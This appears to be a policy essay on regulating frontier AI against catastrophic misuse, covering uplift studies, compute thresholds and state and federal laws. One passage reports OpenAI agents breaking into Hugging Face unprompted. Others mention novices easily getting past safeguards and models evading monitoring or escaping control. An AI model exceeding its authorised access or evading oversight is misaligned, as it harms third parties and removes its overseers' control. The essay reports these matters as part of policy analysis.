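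The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued for a central AI regulator in *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), because people can misuse a general-purpose model in many fields at once. It objected to proposals, backed by companies such as NVIDIA and IBM, to let each industry's existing regulator handle AI in that industry. Under those proposals, neither an airline regulator nor a medical one would have a clear duty to deal with a chatbot that helped someone poison people.

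In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a model can be safe in itself. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The file is malicious, but the model writes the email without access to it. A developer could therefore prevent phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all.

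They see the same difficulty in biology. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to ensure it never helped one. Anderljung and colleagues concede that harmfulness may depend "almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development".

But a safeguard can be worthwhile without stopping all misuse. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the systems around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions to their argument. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They also think blocking all nude images is a worthwhile trade-off for a developer, even though the model can't tell which ones have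 the subject's consent.

The case for a model-level safeguard therefore depends on how much legitimate work it would block by refusing everyone. Refusing to write emails would make a chatbot useless to most offices, whereas refusing detailed questions about the deadliest pathogens would affect a small number of researchers, and the developer could make exceptions for them. Deciding how far the refusals should extend is difficult because a narrow refusal hinders honest biologists little but leaves an attacker free to ask about general laboratory methods.

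Developers can also recover some of the missing context by reviewing all of an account's activity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging requests one at a time, because an analyst may have hundreds of queries to examine and sometimes evidence of an actual attack. Such a review is possible only if the developer or another company hosts the model and keeps records.

Another objection is that nobody can certify a general-purpose model in advance. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator would have to anticipate every task and context, and every tool the system might use, including ones that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation instead. This is a good argument against relying on a single test before release, but it supports the monitoring that Anderljung and colleagues also wanted.

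A single safeguard does not protect every later use of an open-weight model, and a model's weights can become public without its developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

### Regulating uses

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and so has a commercial interest in light regulation of AI developers.

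The case for regulating uses also rests on three premises. The first is that harm depends on context, as the phishing example illustrates. The second is that models are general and easy to copy, so regulating developers burdens thousands of harmless uses and may still miss the harmful one. The third is that most honest activity should remain unregulated, which is easier if the law intervenes only when someone does something wrong.

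Perault adds that American lawmakers did not regulate the basic protocols behind websites and email, and instead held people to account for what they did with them. He also worries that rules for models could weaken competition and leave consumers with fewer choices, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up can't. He would rather spend public money on enforcing existing laws, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI.

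Governments often restrict products in advance when they make mass killing easier. EU law bans the sale of concentrated hydrogen peroxide to the public, although bombing people was already illegal. The hammer is a poor comparison for catastrophic misuse because nobody can kill thousands of people with one. Perault's concern about start-ups is more persuasive, but it applies mainly to rules that cover small developers, which most proposals for frontier AI try to exempt.

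Use-based policy can include defences against misuse as well as punishment for it. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. The equivalents in biology are checks on the materials and services an attacker needs. Unlike a model's refusals, these defences still work against someone who has downloaded the model and removed its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society, which has to adapt to a technology that other people profit from.

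"Regulating use" can mean two things. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball distinguishes rules for particular uses of AI from rules for conduct that apply whatever tool someone uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had just released, could guess someone's mood through a phone camera. Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid using software for this, since a teacher may lawfully do the same by looking at a pupil's face.

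Ball preferred rules for conduct, which would treat fraud the same whether or not the fraudster used AI. He was responding to Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that rules based on use often end up covering far more than rules for the technology itself. The emotion ban arguably supports Hammond, as a reader pointed out beneath the article.

### Biased hiring and other ordinary harms

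The case for use-based rules is much stronger when the harm is an unfair loan refusal or a biased hiring decision. Liability and fines work better for these harms because the party at fault is usually a company that can pay, and the victim can file a complaint. The developer may not know that a customer is using the model to rank job applicants.

An experienced regulator can sometimes apply an existing rule to a use of AI without having to define AI. *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation* (Diallo, 2023) gives an example from lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is decades old, but in 2023 the American consumer finance regulator updated its guidance to cover lenders that use AI. These lenders must ensure that their models don't discriminate against protected groups, and must give rejected applicants a detailed explanation. An American health privacy law likewise applies to AI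 tools that handle patients' data, although it was passed before such tools were common.

New laws can cover too many uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025 and whose basic framework appeared in at least a dozen other states. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI systems to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as banking, insurance, education or employment.

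The bill defined a decision too broadly. It included anything that could have a material effect on the outcome, so it covered many small choices along the way. Suppose a company advertises a job on social media. The website's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, so the company might need an impact assessment to post it. It might need another if it used a chatbot to help write the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with a small business, which seems to be a mistake, because by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that only used AI. But larger companies would have faced the same problem.

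Limiting the definition to software that makes or largely determines the final decision would remove the strangest of these results. HB 1709 is therefore better evidence against broad drafting than against all regulation of use. It also would have done little to prevent catastrophic misuse, because terrorists would not comply with a requirement to file impact assessments.

### Regulating developers

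Ball and Ramakrishnan think model-based rules for frontier AI are also aimed at the wrong target. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by spending more time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold for training compute, but it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

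They also point out that some dangers don't come from the features of any one model. A careless developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them met a legal threshold. A company might also use a powerful model internally and never release it. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, likewise objects that rules for products miss such models.

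Regulating developers rather than models avoids some problems of definition. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a law that required a safety report for each new model would have to specify how large a change makes a model new. A law that regulated developers could instead require them to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they had found in their systems, and to report major decisions between those reports.

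Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A medicine normally doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does, so the law concentrates on approving each medicine. A developer that runs a model for hundreds of millions of people is more like the bank, because its monitoring and security affect the risk every day, while an open-weight model is more like the medicine.

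Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample spending trigger covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Such a trigger would spare start-ups, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than the details of how it trains a model. A company might split itself up to stay below the limit, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there would be few companies to watch. The duties could range from publishing information to undergoing continuous inspection, as nuclear power plants do.

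A spending trigger works less well against misuse, because dangerous abilities spread beyond the biggest spenders. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and the cost of matching it halves every year. Three years later, another firm could match it for $125 million and have no duties under the law. Copying can cost even less. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. A large company could also meet all its duties and still publish a model that attackers misuse.

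Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons. They suggest investing massively in protecting critical infrastructure. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models might become necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They argue that rules for the largest developers would still be needed, because some new risks would appear first in the most advanced systems.

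They also mention triggers that combine a company's spending with the compute used for its models. A law that applied when either figure was high enough would cover a small firm with a large model. It would not cover a small firm whose model was small but dangerous, though that gap matters only if such a model would help an attacker.

### Do models give attackers anything new?

Studies of uplift usually compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, run by the American non-profit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to the two groups. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the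 companies' safety filters off.

The participants spent up to eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result surprised people who had predicted a large benefit from AI.

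For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast the result. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

| Share of novices who complete all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
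| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI may still have helped people in the trial. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. So few people finished all three core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing them.

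Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If a 1.4-fold increase applied to whole plots, seven would succeed for every five that would have succeeded without AI. But the trial excluded some steps a real attacker would need, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that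 the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. A model can explain a method, but novices still have to carry it out by hand. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

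The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, so a trial of novices may be a poor guide to what AI would add to a group like that. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer models may help people more.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, even though the models had safeguards. A legal duty to add safeguards would achieve little if developers could satisfy it with ones that novices easily get past.

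### What developers conclude about their own models

Amazon researchers and outside specialists ran a much larger study of planning than an earlier RAND Corporation trial, which had only 15 teams and found no significant effect. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with limited technical education to write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts who didn't know which participants had used AI graded the plans, and nobody carried any of them out.

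The researchers decided in advance that an improvement would count as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this test for uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the revised model no longer exceeded the limits.

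The chemical results show that a model can sound like an expert without giving an attacker material help. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, the highest share in any field, yet the chemical plans didn't meet the test for material uplift, possibly because people could already find much of the same information online. A law that restricted any model capable of expert-level chemistry would therefore cover many models that made little difference to an attacker.

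According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision in 2025 to apply stricter safeguards to the model. Those earlier company trials were often very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

Reflection, another AI developer, compared its new model with a competitor's instead of with the internet. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection used the result as one input in assessing the additional risk from releasing Beam, although the trial covered only one pathogen and the result wasn't statistically significant.

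Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single release, since an attacker who can already use Kimi K3 gains little from an equally capable model. But it could let risk build up across the industry. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more helpful to attackers than the last, ten releases could raise that helpfulness to about 2.6 times its starting level. A law could avoid this by also requiring a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

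### Acting before the evidence is complete

Trials are slow, so waiting for proof of uplift means new models come out in the meantime. Companies released four frontier models during the Active Site trial, according to an article by one of the people who ran it, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of every model would delay many releases. The article proposes larger trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are accurate.

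It also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them, since good ones take months to build and test. This plan assumes that a company can tighten safeguards after release, so it doesn't work for a model that anyone can download. The case for requiring thorough tests before publication is therefore stronger for such models. Cost isn't a strong objection, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than 1% of the cost of developing a leading model.

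Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 0.7% if a later trial had a worse result, with AI raising novices' success from 5% to 25%. For an outbreak that cost $1 trillion, that increase adds $4 billion a year in expected damage. These estimates are opinions and cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, but they suggest that even a small change in probability could justify expensive precautions.

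Lawmakers also have to consider who will look for dangerous abilities in models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding one triggers new duties, companies will have a reason not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar concern about developers testing their own models for misuse they can't prevent, and would rather have outsiders lead the work. Even outside research may depend on industry money. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded, helped fund the Active Site trial, although the researchers report that funders had no authority over the trial's design.

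## How do laws decide which AI models to cover?

A law that requires developers to look for dangerous abilities must specify which models it covers before anyone knows how dangerous they are. It can select them by training compute, by measured capabilities, or by the developer's size or spending, or it can let a regulator designate models one by one. The laws in force rely mostly on training compute, a single number that a developer can calculate in advance, but by late 2026 it had become a poor indicator of what a model could do.

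### Counting operations

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a computer performs about six operations per weight: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Researchers also call the weights parameters, so the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10¹³) therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a quarter of the 10²⁶ that American states use. A model of the same size would reach the EU threshold at about 8 trillion tokens and the American threshold at about 83 trillion.

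The formula covers only pre-training, and laws differ on what else counts. California's total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. This can add a lot to the total. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, according to writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

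### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main criterion is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As a shortcut, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception.

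The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This power allows the Commission to cover models that a compute test alone would miss, but an official has to notice the model first, just as customs officers have to recognise an unlisted drug precursor.

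The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless they carry systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

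### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

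Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Smaller developers only have to provide a high-level report. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no standard for these documents. Developers have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, but the state doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

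A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute lists the ways this could happen, including a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so it covers catastrophic misuse. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

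The revenue test would exempt a start-up with almost no revenue from the heavier duties, even if it had raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a model above the compute line. A spending trigger would cover it. Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes that approach, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

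A covered model can also cause an incident that the law doesn't require anyone to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without any person telling them to. State officials concluded that the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most incidents the statute defines involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the state may never learn of a near miss.

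New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, largely follow California's law. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the three laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations. New York adds an oversight office, and Illinois requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

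| | Which models | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; others by designation | Any size | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a risk framework and model reports, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
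| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar, with an oversight office and 72 hours to report incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |

The American laws require much less than SB 1047 did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the 2025 bills dropped SB 1047's liability for developers, one of its most controversial provisions. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends these lighter requirements as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Trust but Verify* that disclosure laws produce the evidence lawmakers need to write better laws. Both arguments depend on the law covering the models worth learning about.

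### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the model that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train with about 4 × 10²⁴ a year later. The EU would not presume that the new model carries systemic risk, although it would be just as capable.

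This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Any improvement of more than 2.4-fold takes the model below the EU's line. At sixfold a year, an ability that just reaches the American line today would drop below the EU's in about 15 months.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), many used considerably less, and the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Anthropic therefore can't have reached the low figure by leaving out a stage that California counts.

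The disclosure affects the statutes differently. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still be well above the EU's threshold. A year later, a developer could match its capabilities with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and avoid the presumption that applies above the threshold. But the Act's capability test would still apply, and the Commission could designate the model.

In California, the same model isn't a frontier model on the day of its release. If Anthropic has trained at least one other model above 10²⁶, it is still a large frontier developer and must keep publishing its framework. But the law requires release reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model that leads the world in some dangerous ability without having to produce either. A company that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ would have no duties under the law.

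New York and Illinois use California's definitions, so their laws probably have the same gap. New York's oversight office would have no right to be told about an incident involving a model below the threshold. Illinois's auditors would still examine a company with at least one model above the threshold, but they might find that its framework doesn't cover its other models. Anthropic and its competitors may apply their frameworks to all their leading models anyway, but the public would then be relying on their goodwill, which these laws were meant to supplement.

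Outsiders had misjudged how much compute these models used. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had estimated that one family of them used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now thinks that some used less than 10²⁶, and that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed that figure. A regulator without access to a developer's records would probably do no better at working out which models a law covers.

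### More models above the line, more ability below it

A common complaint about compute thresholds is that they will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that more will exceed the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also warns that regulators will have to raise their thresholds or cope with many qualifying models.

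Kaplan's disclosure seems to suggest the opposite problem, but both can occur at once. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, more training runs cross a fixed compute threshold. As methods improve, the models just below it become more capable. If methods improve sixfold each year, a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP can match one that would have needed nearly 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP two years earlier. The law then covers some models that are mediocre for their time and misses others that would have led the field when the law passed.

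The forecast also assumed that developers would keep scaling up their training runs. If they can advance the frontier without doing so, the count may be lower than expected, but that would give a regulator no reason to think the risk was lower.

A law could keep the number of covered models steady by tying its threshold to the largest training run so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year, by the same forecast. However, pre-training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would rise 16- to 25-fold in two years, while models also became 36 times as efficient. A model just below the new threshold would then be as capable as one that would have needed roughly 600 to 900 times the original threshold's compute two years earlier.

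To keep covering the same dangerous ability, the compute threshold would instead have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, which would bring in smaller and smaller developers. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between covering only the most advanced models and covering every model with the dangerous ability. A rule against catastrophic misuse should generally cover every such model, because one that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better one comes out, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

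California's procedure for revising its definitions is weak. The Department of Technology must send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but legislators can ignore them. Under the statute, the department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria, so it will be hard to replace.

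### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a narrower use of compute, which is to identify models that might be dangerous. Developers of those models would have to notify a regulator and carry out evaluations and risk assessments. The results would help determine what safeguards a model needs, a decision Heim and Koessler don't think should be based on compute alone. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

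Laws need a cheap filter to choose which models to test, because good tests are expensive. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and repeating it for each of the 900,000 models on Hugging Face would cost about $1.7 trillion. Developers can count training operations at almost no cost, and they know the approximate total before training begins, when there is still time to secure the building where they will store the weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar filter when it makes plants declare large quantities of unlisted chemicals. Inspectors use the declared tonnage to decide where to look, though a high tonnage doesn't mean a plant has done anything wrong.

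A filter's misses are much more serious than its false alarms. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer only has to do some paperwork and testing, but nobody examines a model that falls below the line. Epoch AI and its co-writers list several ways a model can become more capable without adding much to its official total.

- *Reasoning training.* OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Adding 10% to a model that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would bring it only to 2.6 × 10²⁵.
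- *Distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance on 3% of the compute. If that held for a frontier model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its student would need only 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both lines. Most rules don't count the teacher's training. DistilBERT was a tiny model by current standards, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier.
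- *Tools.* A model does better at many tasks when it can search the web or run code, and nobody has to retrain it.

Regulators could easily close some of the gaps in coverage. The American states could lower their training-compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would have covered only 33 known models from a dozen developers in mid-2025. They could also apply the release and incident duties to every leading model from a company that already counts as a large developer, regardless of how much compute the model used. Neither change would cover a small company that distils a dangerous model, and the lower threshold would soon need to be lowered again.

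Epoch AI and its co-writers still expect frontier abilities to appear first in the models with the largest budgets. Kaplan's figures weaken that assumption but don't refute it, because the company's largest models may have led in the most dangerous abilities. Nesov makes a related point about how fast the danger spreads. If an ability first takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and new methods make training three times as efficient, a developer still needs 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency instead improved sixfold a year, the requirement would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP in just under two years.

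### Testing what a model can do

Laws could instead cover models that can do something dangerous, regardless of the resources used to train them. This capability trigger would cover dangerous models that were distilled or trained efficiently, and would exempt a huge model that is only good at writing poetry. It has two serious weaknesses. Nobody can apply it until the model exists, and by then a thief may already have had the chance to copy the weights. It also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn.

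Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing an ability that triggers $50 million worth of safeguards. A developer that tests pays $12 million on average, and one that doesn't test pays nothing unless it is fined. If the regulator catches half of the developers that skip the test, the fine has to exceed $24 million to make testing the cheaper choice. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company may still test out of concern for the public or its reputation, but the law would give it a financial incentive not to.

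Heim and Koessler's arrangement largely avoids this problem, because the compute threshold triggers the duty to test and a developer can't escape that duty by remaining ignorant of what its model can do. Developers still have an incentive to test half-heartedly, because a model's score depends on how skilfully the testers question it, what tools they give it and how long they try. Compulsory tests therefore need rules about how much effort testers make, or testers who don't gain from a low score.

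Developers could instead measure a model's general ability during training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they use **perplexity**, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better. Companies would voluntarily adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity has an advantage over compute because an efficient training method improves the score even if it uses fewer operations.

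Kaplan replied that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pre-training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety problems.

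Anthropic would rather test what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much it contributes to building its successors. This combination covers more of what matters, but it is more complicated and gives the company more to dispute. Both proposals come from companies that the limits would bind, and neither addresses misuse specifically. A model's ability to predict text is a poor indicator of whether it would help a novice grow a virus.

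### Proposals in Congress

Some of the federal proposals of 2026 follow the states' approach, and others use triggers based on danger. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) follows the states' approach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with two more members from each party. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill starts from the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but lets the Department of Commerce change it by rule. After Kaplan's disclosure, this may be the bill's most useful feature, because officials could lower the threshold without a new act of Congress.

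The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and report safety incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. The bill grew out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that package the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

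Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were discussing a stronger law in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers would have a **duty of care**, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The law would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", but the senators had published no text, so it was unclear who would measure those capabilities or how. The senators were also still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

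Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that bases government action on the risk of specific harms from a model, rather than on compute or a general measure of ability. Politico obtained details of the bill in October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the government could act against a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from the model creating or releasing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

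Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

This trigger is based on the harm itself, but it requires a lot of evidence. A model that makes it slightly easier for thousands of people to plan an attack may never pose an imminent risk that an evaluator can identify, even if it makes an attack more likely. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover a model that only gives advice to a human attacker, which is the usual worry about misuse. California's definition explicitly includes that case. The reported list also leaves out chemical weapons.

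Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, responded on 9 October in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal law must replace the states' rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The free-market R Street Institute attacked it in *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing.

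None of these plans had become law by mid-November. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) reports that members of the next Congress want stricter rules, but that the president, who prefers light regulation, might veto a bill. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ will therefore probably remain the main American test for some time, unless the states change it.

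## Can access to AI models be licensed and their developers inspected?

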